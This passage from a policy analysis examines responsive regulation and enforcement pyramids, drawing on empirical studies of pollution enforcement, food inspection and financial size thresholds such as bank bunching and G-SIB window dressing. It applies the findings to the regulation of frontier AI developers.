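A firm moves up the pyramid because of its conduct, regardless of its size or the capability of its products. Baldwin and Black report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that a firm can cause widespread harm and get a mild response because it cooperates, while an uncooperative firm gets a harsh response to a trivial offence.

Ayres and Braithwaite would have the law cap sanctions, limit the offences they apply to, and let firms appeal to the courts. These limits protect a firm that has done little harm, but not the public if a cooperative firm has a dangerous product. In AI, minimum duties based on a model's capability could protect the public. They would apply regardless of the developer's record, while its conduct would determine how closely the regulator checks and how hard it punishes.

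For example, the floor for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might be outside testing before release and strong protection against theft. A developer with an excellent record would still have to meet both requirements, but might face only one inspection a year. A developer that hid a failed test might face monthly inspections and a fine, and eventually lose permission to release models. The careless advertising company from the earlier example would face the same escalation, but starting from a much lower floor.

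Scholz's model suggests that a high floor can make cooperation harder to sustain. If meeting the floor lowers a compliant firm's payoff by 0.5 per round and evading firms ignore it, compliance earns 2.5 under a flexible regulator and −0.5 under a strict one. The w needed to sustain cooperation then rises from 0.67 to 0.83. To bring it back to 0.67, the regulator would have to make strict enforcement lower the payoff of every firm under it by another 0.75 per round. A regulator that raises the floor may therefore also need heavier sanctions or quicker detection.

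Escalation by conduct also closes only some of the gaps between tiers. A developer that leaves compute out of its reported total is breaking the rules and would move up the pyramid. Stopping training just below a threshold breaks no rule. Ayres and Braithwaite would still get tough with firms that exploit loopholes against the spirit of the law, but a regulator could do so only if the statute allowed it. The small laboratory whose dangerous biology model falls below a compute threshold has done nothing wrong, so a regulator that responds only to conduct has no reason to act.

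### When the first offence cannot be undone

Tit-for-tat punishes a firm's first evasion only in the next round. This delay is tolerable if the evasion releases a few extra tons of pollution. But the condition on w contains only the firm's payoffs, so it stays the same if the first evasion lets somebody steal a dangerous model. Baldwin and Black object that a regulator facing potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher rungs.

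Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption, which implies that a good enough reason can override it. According to Baldwin and Black, he later argued that negotiation should still come first, but that the next step should depend on the firm's motives and competence. Well-meaning firms would get more negotiation and a chance to repair the harm, calculating firms would face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones would lose their licences. Ayres and Braithwaite had already accepted that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will deal with only once. They thought governments could afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offences.

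This answers the objection only if the regulator can judge a firm before it offends, which is difficult with a new AI developer. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), a post on a regulation blog, describes officials who faced similar ignorance and inverted the pyramid, enforcing new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first and becoming more flexible as they learned how firms behaved and planned to comply. Starting strict would annoy some AI developers that would have cooperated anyway, but that is a minor drawback if the first offence could be a disaster.

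A better answer is to rely less on punishment. Baldwin and Black describe a rival approach, "smart regulation", whose proponents put more weight on preventive controls such as screening. A requirement to get permission before releasing a dangerous model would belong to the floor of duties, and the pyramid would apply to developers that break the terms of that permission. The first-offence problem would then be limited to what the screening misses, including theft or misuse before release.

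### Missing rungs

If a broadcasting regulator's only sanction is to take a station off the air, the regulator will hardly ever use it, and broadcasters know this. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with five offences of rising seriousness and two sanctions, which suit only the third and fourth offences. Both sanctions are too harsh for the two lightest offences, so these go unpunished. Both are too lenient for the worst offence, so a bold firm may profit from committing it. They conclude that the regulator needs at least three more sanctions.

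Middle rungs also discourage stalling. Even when complying is cheap, a firm may do better by holding out and negotiating if the delay doesn't increase the penalty. It loses that advantage if each month of delay moves it up a rung.

This is good advice for legislators, but it does not help a regulator that lacks the powers. Baldwin and Black add that courts often impose fines too small to deter, and that regulators may fear the political reaction if they escalate. De-escalating can be hard too, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the regulator must treat a reformed firm as trustworthy. The field trials address whether inspectors and firms behave this way, and the case reports cover the sanctions AI regulators hold.

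### What the regulator cannot see

Baldwin and Black argue that responsive regulation isn't responsive enough. Besides a firm's compliance record, they want regulators to respond to its attitudes and ways of working, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. For example, a firm's culture or competitors may influence it more than the regulator does. That seems likely for an AI developer racing to release a model before its rivals.

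British sea fishing shows why a regulator's own performance matters. Inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and landings, so the quota system relied on crews to report their own catches, and many under-reported. Nobody could tell how many offences went undetected, or therefore whether enforcement worked. The pyramid is little help with this problem because it deals with how to respond to offences already found. A compute threshold that relies on developers' own totals has the same weakness as the quota system.

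Several regulators may also oversee the same activity. The British rules on identifying cattle involved a veterinary service, a payments agency and local authorities. Tit-for-tat requires the firm to understand what will happen if it evades the rules, and Baldwin and Black warn that mixed messages from different regulators can obscure the threat. They concede that their approach may be too demanding for regulators with limited time and money. The approach is more useful as a checklist than as a rule for deciding what to do next.

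Ford (2013), in *Prospects for scalability*, links the scalability of responsive regulation to relationships and uncertainty. Scholz cites figures that show why relationships are hard to scale. The American workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's dairy inspectorate had one for every 63. The dairy inspectors could get to know their firms, but the safety inspectors mostly could not, and their agency had a reputation for applying rules rigidly. An AI regulator could know a dozen leading developers well, but not the thousands of firms that adapt their models. Even with the developers it knew well, it would still face the uncertainty gap.

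### Why the pyramid became popular

Ayres and Braithwaite described responsiveness as an attitude, denied that there was one best way to regulate, and never meant the pyramid to stand alone. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* attributes the book's success partly to timing, since it offered something to both sides of a stalled argument between supporters of strict regulation and supporters of deregulation. The sociologist Susan Silbey had used the word "responsive" critically in 1984, when she blamed the failures of American regulation on agencies that were too responsive to their public constituencies.

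Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that the pyramid appealed to inspectors because it justified the professional freedom they already wanted, and to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism. As a result, according to Mascini, the literature reduced the theory to the pyramid and neglected the questions of value that Ayres and Braithwaite had put at its centre. AI regulators could make the same mistake. They can use a pyramid to decide how to respond when a developer breaks its safety commitments, but somebody still has to decide how much risk those commitments should allow, and whether the developer or the public should make that decision.

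## Field trials, surveys and enforcement records: does escalation work?

The theory predicts that a regulator that gets stricter as a firm's conduct worsens will get more compliance, and less resentment, than one that is always strict or always lenient. Researchers have tested this by counting published cases, surveying firms, following inspectors at work, and modelling years of enforcement records. The one large randomised trial varied the number of inspections but not the penalties, so even the best evidence on escalation is indirect.

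### Counting the published cases

*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a review by Jeroen van der Heijden, started with more than a thousand journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 30 of them measured how well responsive regulation performed, and they covered 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in 8 cases and worse in 6. In the other 10, either there was no clear difference or the result depended on how individual officials applied it and how firms experienced it.

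A tally like this gives a large effect the same weight as a barely visible one. The successes include a substantial rise in Florida's tax revenue and a modest improvement in garment manufacturers' respect for human rights standards, but half of them are reported without a number. Many of the studies also examined policies less than five years old. Of the 24 cases, 19 involved tit-for-tat and only 5 involved enforced self-regulation, the version closest to AI developers' safety frameworks.

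In the Chinese energy-efficiency programme mentioned earlier, one of the successes, officials started strict and relaxed once they knew the firms. This supports adjusting enforcement to firms' conduct, but it is evidence against always starting with persuasion.

The articles are more informative about when escalation works. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, van der Heijden's summary of the review, escalation is likely to work better when the regulator and the industry meet repeatedly and the industry knows that the regulator will carry out its threats. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a friendly first approach as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. Firms that already distrust the regulator can become more distrustful if it treats them harshly.

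### What firms perceive and what inspectors do

The pyramid is supposed to change a firm's sense of duty as well as its calculations. Parker (2021) explains in *From responsive regulation to ecological compliance* that punishment should seem more legitimate to a firm if the regulator has tried dialogue first. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) looked for both effects among Australian firms that the competition regulator had investigated. They asked how the regulator had treated the firms at each stage and how the firms had reacted.

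The survey found little sign that the regulator had practised tit-for-tat. Where it had, there was a little evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. Nielsen and Parker also measured a "restorative" style, which relies on respectful dialogue and repairing the harm. This style was associated with better attitudes but no clear change in behaviour.

The survey could not test tit-for-tat well because the firms had experienced little of it. It also relied on firms' own accounts, and a firm that resented its penalty may remember the regulator as less reasonable than it was. Still, the survey found a split between attitudes and behaviour, so a regulator on good terms with a company cannot infer that the company is complying.

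Dutch food inspectors had officially adopted responsive regulation but applied it very unevenly. For *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2008), van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. Eight of the inspectors thought that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, and four thought the reverse. In an exercise, 23 inspectors read the same case file and proposed 11 different responses, from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. Across the set of cases, one team imposed a fine 86% of the time and the other 26%.

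The two teams differed in the same way at work. At a summer festival, one team issued many fines while the other gave advice, so stallholders' treatment depended on which side of the field they were on. The teams also disagreed about whether restaurants had to refrigerate Peking duck. One restaurant owner greeted an inspector by asking which team he came from.

Inspectors often could not use the response they thought best. Some gave up on a fine because they expected the office that processed fines to reject it, and others felt obliged to impose fines they thought would backfire. Language was the biggest obstacle. One owner, fined for harmful substances in his frying oil, thought the offence was that the oil had been too hot.

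*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) found that businesses tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. An inspector who thinks he is still at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid may therefore already have provoked the resistance that persuasion is meant to avoid. The study covers one agency and did not measure whether food became safer, but it shows that an escalation policy can go wrong when inspectors apply it.

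### A randomised trial of inspections in India

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of more frequent inspections. They randomly divided 960 industrial plants into two groups of 480 and doubled the inspection rate for one group. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing plants it suspected. According to the paper's supplement, the officials who decided on sanctions did not know which group a plant was in, so they had no reason to treat the groups differently.

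Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. At plants that had neither extra inspections nor a reminder letter, about 60% of pollution readings were within the legal limit. Extra inspections raised this by about 2.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate check, the share of readings below the limit rose detectably, but the share below various multiples of the limit did not. This suggests that plants slightly over the limit cleaned up while the dirtiest did not. The reminder letter had no measurable effect.

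Duflo and colleagues think the effect was weak because random visits found few of the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might be inspected ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial, they estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial measured the small effect of the extra visits directly, but the threefold figure depends on how the model represents plants' decisions to install equipment.

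Most inspections in the regulator's records had no consequences for the plant, which may be another reason why extra visits achieved little. Officials left the plant alone about 70% of the time even after a reading more than five times the limit. They did respond to conduct, and were about 25 percentage points more likely to leave a plant alone if it had just installed equipment.

In one case, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, but it did nothing. Four months later the regulator ordered it to close, and the plant installed pollution equipment within 16 days. Inspectors returned twice in the following week and the plant again did nothing, presumably because its managers thought the matter was settled. After a second closure order in May, the plant changed its production process within eight days, and the regulator lifted the order in June. The regulator's recorded actions ranged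 from letters and closure warnings to closure orders and cutting off electricity or water, with no fines in between. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect officials with so few intermediate penalties to leave many offences unpunished.

The regulator also knew too little about what plants emitted, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In a companion experiment in Gujarat, private auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute that ran the experiment. When EPIC's own team measured the same plants without the auditors' knowledge, it found that 59% broke the limit. Inaccurate reports fell by nearly 80% after a reform that removed the auditors' conflict of interest and offered them a small bonus for accuracy. A regulator acting on the original audits would have escalated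 against very few of the plants that broke the limit.

### Escalating penalties for American polluters

The trial in India did not vary what happened to repeat offenders. The best evidence on that comes from the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies enforce the Clean Air Act by classifying each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". A plant becomes a high priority violator through serious or repeated violations, and can leave that class only by resolving every outstanding violation.

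A Texas oil refinery entered the top class of scrutiny in 2011, after someone wrongly closed a valve and a pipeline leaked benzene. Its next small release, in 2012, drew twice the usual fine because of that status. The refinery returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that if fines did not escalate but their total stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. They also estimated that, without escalation, the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage at its current level.

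The working paper (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) has slightly different totals but a detailed account of the method. It uses records on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. Each quarter, inspectors visited about 8% of the plants in compliance, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high priority violators. The average fine per quarter was $40 for plants in compliance, $610 for regular violators and $8,050 for high priority violators.

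Escalation can bring a plant into compliance with fewer fines, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a violation costs $200,000 to fix, the repair takes one quarter, and a plant that ignores the problem stays in violation for ten quarters. With a flat fine of $25,000 a quarter, ignoring the violation costs $250,000 and fixing it costs $225,000, including the first fine, so the plant fixes it. If the regulator instead waives the first quarter's fine and charges $25,000 in each later quarter, ignoring the violation costs $225,000 and fixing it costs $200,000. The plant still fixes it, and the regulator collects no fines. If the regulator waived the later fines too, the plant would not make the repair.

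Real plants differ in their costs, which the regulator cannot see. Some invest as soon as they become regular violators, while others wait until the higher fines begin. Blundell and colleagues inferred these costs from how plants responded to enforcement, which varied between regions and industries, then simulated other systems of fines.

| Simulated policy | Plants in the top class | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
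|---|---|---|---|
| Current escalation | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Fines doubled in the top class | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | 1.7% | $54,760 | $1.31 million |

The jump in damage depends heavily on how much plants' costs differ. If the model gives all plants the same costs, equal fines raise damage only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million, which is within the margin of error. The version with different costs is more believable because it fits the record of repeated investments much better. But it predicts that almost a third of plants would fall into a class that now holds about one in seventy. No American regulator has run a system of equal fines, so nobody can check that prediction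 against experience.

The simulation removes the extra fines and other costs of being in the top class, such as damage to a plant's reputation, but keeps the more frequent inspections, so it doesn't estimate what would happen if repeat violators got no special treatment. Because a single serious violation can put a plant in the top class, some of the measured benefit comes from punishing serious violations rather than repeated ones.

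In the simulation, doubling the fines in the top class cut damage by less than 3%. Once a plant faces a clear difference between the classes, raising the top penalties appears to add little. This is some evidence against the idea that a regulator with a harsher final sanction can rely more on persuasion, although the simulation did not test the threat of closure.

### Combining different measures

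*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It compared laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspection, and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

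They take this as support for mixing inspection, education and punishment, as responsive regulation does. But an agency that fines and educates every firm at once combines measures without escalating, so its success would not show whether persuasion should come first.

The quality of the evidence is also in dispute. 3ie, a research organisation that appraises reviews, has "low" confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues but "high" confidence in a longer review by largely the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Simpson and colleagues finished their literature search in summer 2012, before the Indian and American studies appeared. In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a reply to Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 article, Braithwaite (2016) welcomed the number of useful studies it had found but said they were limited for most of its tests. His caution is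 worth taking seriously because the pooled results favour his own theory.

### Where the results conflict

Discretion worked well in Gujarat, India, where the regulator chose which plants to visit and guessed which were dirtiest much better than chance. It worked badly in the Netherlands, where inspectors chose how to respond to violations they had already found and treated similar businesses very differently. A regulator can accommodate both results by letting officials choose whom to inspect but holding them to common rules on sanctions. The American system partly does this, because EPA guidance directs officials to treat violators in similar situations alike.

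Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, conclude from a literature review that choosing which firms to target for inspection achieves compliance more cheaply but exposes the regulator to more pressure from interest groups. An agency could guard against this by keeping some random inspections. These would find fewer serious violations than targeted ones, but they would show whether the agency was overlooking firms it should have suspected.

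Another puzzle is why Nielsen and Parker found so little tit-for-tat in Australia when escalation is plain in the American records. The Australian study asked firms what they had experienced, while the American one counted inspections and fines. The American classes are also written down and come with deadlines, so a plant can tell when it has moved up. An Australian firm under investigation had to work out from the regulator's behaviour whether the regulator was being stricter. If this explains the different findings, escalation depends on firms being able to see the steps, which also fits the misunderstandings in the Netherlands.

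The weak effect of extra inspections in India is consistent with the large benefit of escalation in the United States. An inspection mostly changes the chance that a regulator finds a violation, while escalation changes the consequences for the firm. A firm that expects officials to let most violations go has little reason to fear another inspection.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Almost all of this evidence covers large numbers of small businesses, whose violations are common enough to count and can usually be corrected. Frontier AI has about a dozen leading developers, and the harms that matter most are rare and may be irreversible. American plants in compliance entered the top class at a rate of 0.14% a quarter. At that rate, a regulator overseeing a dozen developers would wait about 15 years on average for the first case. AI developers may well break rules more often, but a regulator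 could not estimate the effect of escalation from so few firms, so the 164% figure has no useful equivalent in AI.

The finding about auditors probably does carry over to AI, because it depends on the auditors' incentives and not on the number of firms. A company that tests a developer's models and wants to be hired again next year has a similar reason to report good news. The remedy used in Gujarat would also be practical in AI. A regulator could assign and pay the testers, and have a second team repeat some tests without warning.

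More inspection is also unlikely to help much in AI if inspectors look in the wrong places or nobody acts on what they find. The threefold advantage of targeting does not carry over to a regulator with a dozen developers, which can visit them all. It would still have to choose which models, training runs and internal uses to examine, and random checks could easily miss the worst problem. Among the thousands of firms that adapt existing models, choosing which to inspect would matter as much as it did in Gujarat.

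Inconsistent judgement could be a bigger problem in AI than in food safety. Dutch inspectors disagreed about a duck outside a refrigerator, while AI officials would have to interpret tests that leave real doubt about what a model can do. Having a single team handle all the leading developers could avoid some of the inconsistency, but that advantage would be lost if several agencies or countries shared the work.

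The American evidence on fines is hardest to apply to the most severe harms. Escalation saves money and reduces conflict by penalizing first violations lightly, but it also allows more of them. In the simulation, fines equal to the extra damage cut the share of regular violators from 3.4% to 1.6% and reduced pollution by 13%, but the average fine was about 180 times as large. Blundell and colleagues suggest that regulators find it costly to impose such fines. The extra first violations are tolerable for most air pollution, but not for irreversible harm.

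Delay is also a problem. When a high priority violator invested in pollution control, it was back in full compliance by the end of the next quarter only 49% of the time. The plant kept polluting in the meantime, and a developer still repairing its security could have a model stolen in the same period. This is another reason to set a floor based on capability and keep escalation for smaller, more frequent breaches, such as late incident reports, incomplete records or skipped tests. Like the breaches in the studies, these are ones a regulator can see and the developer can correct, and they recur often enough for the developer to learn the consequences.

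Escalating over small breaches could distract a regulator from large ones. Regulatory Frontlines reports that agencies tend to pursue easy cases, and that outside groups are more likely to report visible, low-risk violations than hidden, high-risk ones. Some companies also have all the safety procedures the law requires but don't follow them, which only close monitoring will reveal. An AI regulator could reduce the danger by listing in advance the breaches that always count as serious, whatever the developer's record. The EPA did this for some violations, so a plant that failed to get a required permit could go straight into the most serious class.

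## Statistical evidence from financial thresholds

Banks and listed companies regularly publish their size, so economists can see how they behave as they approach a threshold. Some banks lend less all year, while others move business off their books for the last few days of December. A regulator needs to tell these responses apart because the second, unlike the first, mostly changes the size a bank reports rather than the bank itself.

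### Banks near $10 billion

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Under the act, once an American bank grows past $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises it. The bank also earns less from debit cards, because the act caps the fee it receives for each payment. Until Congress lifted the requirement in 2018, banks of this size also had to run stress tests to estimate whether they would survive a recession.

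Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study to test whether crossing one of the act's thresholds was expensive. This method infers expected costs from how share prices respond to relevant news, and the results implied higher net costs for banks above the thresholds. Banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that these banks wanted to delay the new duties or to make sure that any growth was worthwhile. The higher rates may reflect the 
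fact that a bank with room for only a few more loans has good reason to choose the most profitable ones.

Few banks held back from crossing the threshold. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 25 of 167 banks near $10 billion (about 15%) crossed it before the act, compared with 16 of 217 (about 7%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, 32 or 33 of the 217 would have crossed, so roughly 16 banks stayed below the threshold that might otherwise have crossed it. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the weak economy after the crisis probably explains part of it.

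Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks grew more slowly as they approached the $10 billion threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

Suppose, for example, that crossing the line costs a bank $20 million a year and each extra $1 billion of assets earns it $10 million a year. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion earns an extra $2 million but loses $20 million, so it is $18 million a year worse off. If it instead buys a rival with $3 billion in assets, it earns an extra $30 million and is $10 million a year better off. The notch therefore gives banks a reason to stay below the line until they can jump well past it.

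A compute threshold could have the same effect. A developer that has kept its models just under 10^26 FLOP has little reason to train the next one at 1.1 × 10^26, because it would take on all the upper-tier duties for a slightly better model. It might go straight to 5 × 10^26. The first of its models to get outside testing would then be far more powerful than anything the regulator had seen from that developer.

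The banks near $10 billion changed their actual business, not just the figure they reported, but it is hard to see how this served the purpose of the rules. The duties that still apply at that threshold are meant to protect consumers and shops. When a bank stayed small to avoid them, its customers went without the extra protection and its borrowers paid more.

Some firms also benefit from a regulatory duty. In *Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth*, Vijayaraghavan and Wu (2021) studied a rule that made an audit compulsory for banks with more than $500 million in assets. Banks near the threshold slowed their growth too, but those with a higher cost of debt did so less, perhaps because an audit reassures lenders. By the same logic, an AI developer whose customers want proof of outside testing would have less reason to avoid a rule requiring it.

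### Moving the line and dividing the step

Officials have mostly responded to avoidance at the bank thresholds by proposing to move them. In October 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested adjusting the thresholds for inflation, while Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, preferred to adjust them for growth (Sagalow, S&P Global, 2025). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Fed was considering a five-year indexing mechanism for fixed-dollar thresholds in the regulations it alone controls. The $10 billion thresholds are in the act, so only Congress can change them.

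Indexing stops inflation from pushing a bank into a higher tier when its business hasn't grown in real terms. But duties would still jump at the new threshold, so banks would still have a reason to stop just below it.

Until 2019, most of the extra rules for large banks began together at $50 billion. Regulators then reduced this jump by replacing the single class with four, so each threshold now adds a smaller set of duties. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) examined the years from 2016 to 2023 in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* and found that the change reduced bunching.

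That fits the worked example in the section on economic theory, where splitting one step into two shortened each retreat. But the reform also relieved some banks of duties altogether, and a bank has no reason to stay below a threshold that no longer adds to its duties. Less bunching is therefore weak evidence that the new thresholds are better placed. One of the banks that benefited from the lighter rules failed in 2023, as the case reports describe.

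*Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report on bank thresholds, says that a simple asset threshold leaves little room for regulatory arbitrage, meaning the use of gaps between rules to escape them. Evidence from the $10 billion threshold partly supports this, since banks near it seem to have grown more slowly rather than merely relabelling their assets. Other measures of size are easier for banks to manipulate.

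### Small companies and the $75 million line

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires a listed company to assess its internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate, and to have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors and other insiders.

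Small companies had a good reason to want the delay. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, finds that larger companies pay more to comply but that the cost burdens smaller ones more heavily. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the delay as a natural experiment, since similar companies faced different rules depending on their float. Compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress intended, but it imposed costs and on balance lowered the market value of small companies.

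In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared companies that stayed under the threshold with control firms to find out how they did it. Some invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which shrinks the company itself. Some reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. Others released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to push the share price down.

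These methods affect the company very differently. Suppose outsiders hold 10 million shares worth $7.60 each, for a float of $76 million. If a director buys 200,000 of them, the float falls to about $74.5 million and the company avoids the audit, though its business is the same size. A fall of 15 cents in the share price has the same effect. The SEC measures float on one day each year, so the price only has to be low on that day.

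Companies can also grow in ways that the threshold doesn't count. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that a company near the threshold has a reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, because new shares add to its float and new debt does not. A rule meant to protect investors can therefore lead a company to take on more debt while it expands without an audit of its controls.

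The avoidance at $75 million was therefore partly real shrinkage and partly manipulation of the measured number, and only some of the companies near the line engaged in it. Congress responded by making the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010, and in 2020 the SEC extended it to companies with a float of up to $700 million if their annual revenue was below $100 million. Those companies no longer have a reason to stay under $75 million, because they now have the exemption that the avoiders wanted. This is a remedy only if the check was not worth its cost.

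### The largest banks in the last week of the year

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, ranks the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure would do. It combines 13 indicators, such as total exposures and payments activity, into a score that approximates a bank's share of worldwide activity. Banks that score at least 130 points must fund themselves with extra capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. The surcharge starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets and rises in steps every 100 points.

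A bank's capital surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5% when its score goes from 229 to 230 points. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that point means €5 billion more capital. Most of the indicators used for the score come from the bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting back just before that day and rebuilding afterwards, which regulators call window dressing.

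In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues calculated quarterly G-SIB scores for 97 euro area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at banks that did not have to report them. They fell by about 13.9 points at the eight banks already subject to the capital surcharge, which is a seventh of the distance between two surcharge thresholds. Among the banks that had to report, those close to a threshold in the previous year reduced their scores more.

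Banks do less business at the end of December anyway, so a dip alone is weak evidence of window-dressing. To account for this, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared two groups of banks before and after the surcharge took effect in 2016, using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. One group expected to be just below a step, and the other was above a step or far from one. The holidays affect both groups, and the two groups behaved alike before 2016. Afterwards, the banks just below a step cut their derivatives at year-end much more sharply than the others.

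Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge accounts for about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or €30 trillion. That figure is notional, meaning it is the sum of the amounts used to calculate payments on the contracts, and the money at risk is far smaller. It is around 5% of the world market, though in a shorter account of the study, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), they give a range of 3% to 5%. They are less sure about repos, short-term loans in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, because that result depends more on each bank's type of business.

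Most of this changes the measured number but not the risk. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that banks subject to the surcharge cut their exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other large banks did, and rebuilt them about twice as strongly in January. Naylor and colleagues describe an even clearer case from Bassi and others' study of daily repo trades. In the last four days of the year, three banks close to a step reduced the repos that appeared on their balance sheets but kept up those that did not, while three banks further from a step reduced neither. Six banks is a very small sample, but the holidays can't easily explain that pattern.

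A bank that cuts back at year-end raises the scores of banks that do not, because each score is a share of the total. This particularly disadvantages retail banks, which have fewer positions they can quickly unwind. Clients also find it harder to trade in late December, and markets become more volatile. According to another study that Naylor and colleagues cite, up to 13 European banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end cuts, and three escaped the surcharge.

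The surcharge may also have worked as intended. Behn and colleagues found that, apart from the yearly dips, the scores of the largest euro area banks declined over a long period, which suggests that some of them became less important to the financial system. The same threshold can produce both genuine and cosmetic responses, and a regulator that looked only at year-end figures would mistake the dips for part of the decline.

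The industry rejects much of this. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case for systematic window dressing by its members. It says other economic forces might explain the movements. The Forum has an obvious interest in the answer. To explain Naylor and colleagues' result, those forces would also have to affect banks just below a step more than other large banks, and only since 2016. The objection is stronger for individual banks, because an average across 70 banks doesn't prove that any particular one was window dressing.

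Banks just above a step cut back less than those just below. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expect supervisors to overrule a small drop in their score. National supervisors can use their own judgement to move a bank up a step, with the Basel Committee's approval, and the conditions for moving one down are stricter. If Naylor and colleagues are right, a credible power to overrule the formula discourages avoidance even when supervisors seldom use it. The European Commission can similarly place an AI model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier.

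### Averages instead of a single day

The Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. Suppose a bank's score is 240 for most of the year, and it cuts back to 225 in the last week. Under the year-end rule, it falls below the threshold at 230 and its capital requirement drops by half a percentage point. With daily averages, its score is 239.7, so its requirement stays the same. The bank would have to stay at 225 for more than eight months to bring its average below 230, so it would really be smaller for most of the year.

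However, if the average used only the four quarter-ends, the bank could still report 225 by cutting back for four short periods instead of one.

There is already some evidence that averaging works. The leverage ratio, another capital rule, compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Banks in the European Union could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions made banks average their daily positions. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because banking differs between countries in other ways, but banks withdrew more where the rule gave them more to gain by doing so.

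Averaging costs more to administer, and the trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA argued that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October, more than two and a half years after the proposal and a decade after the surcharge took effect. Its standards have no legal force until member countries adopt them, so nobody can yet measure the amendments' effect on the surcharge. A similar delay would be a serious problem in AI, where a developer may replace its best model several times a year.

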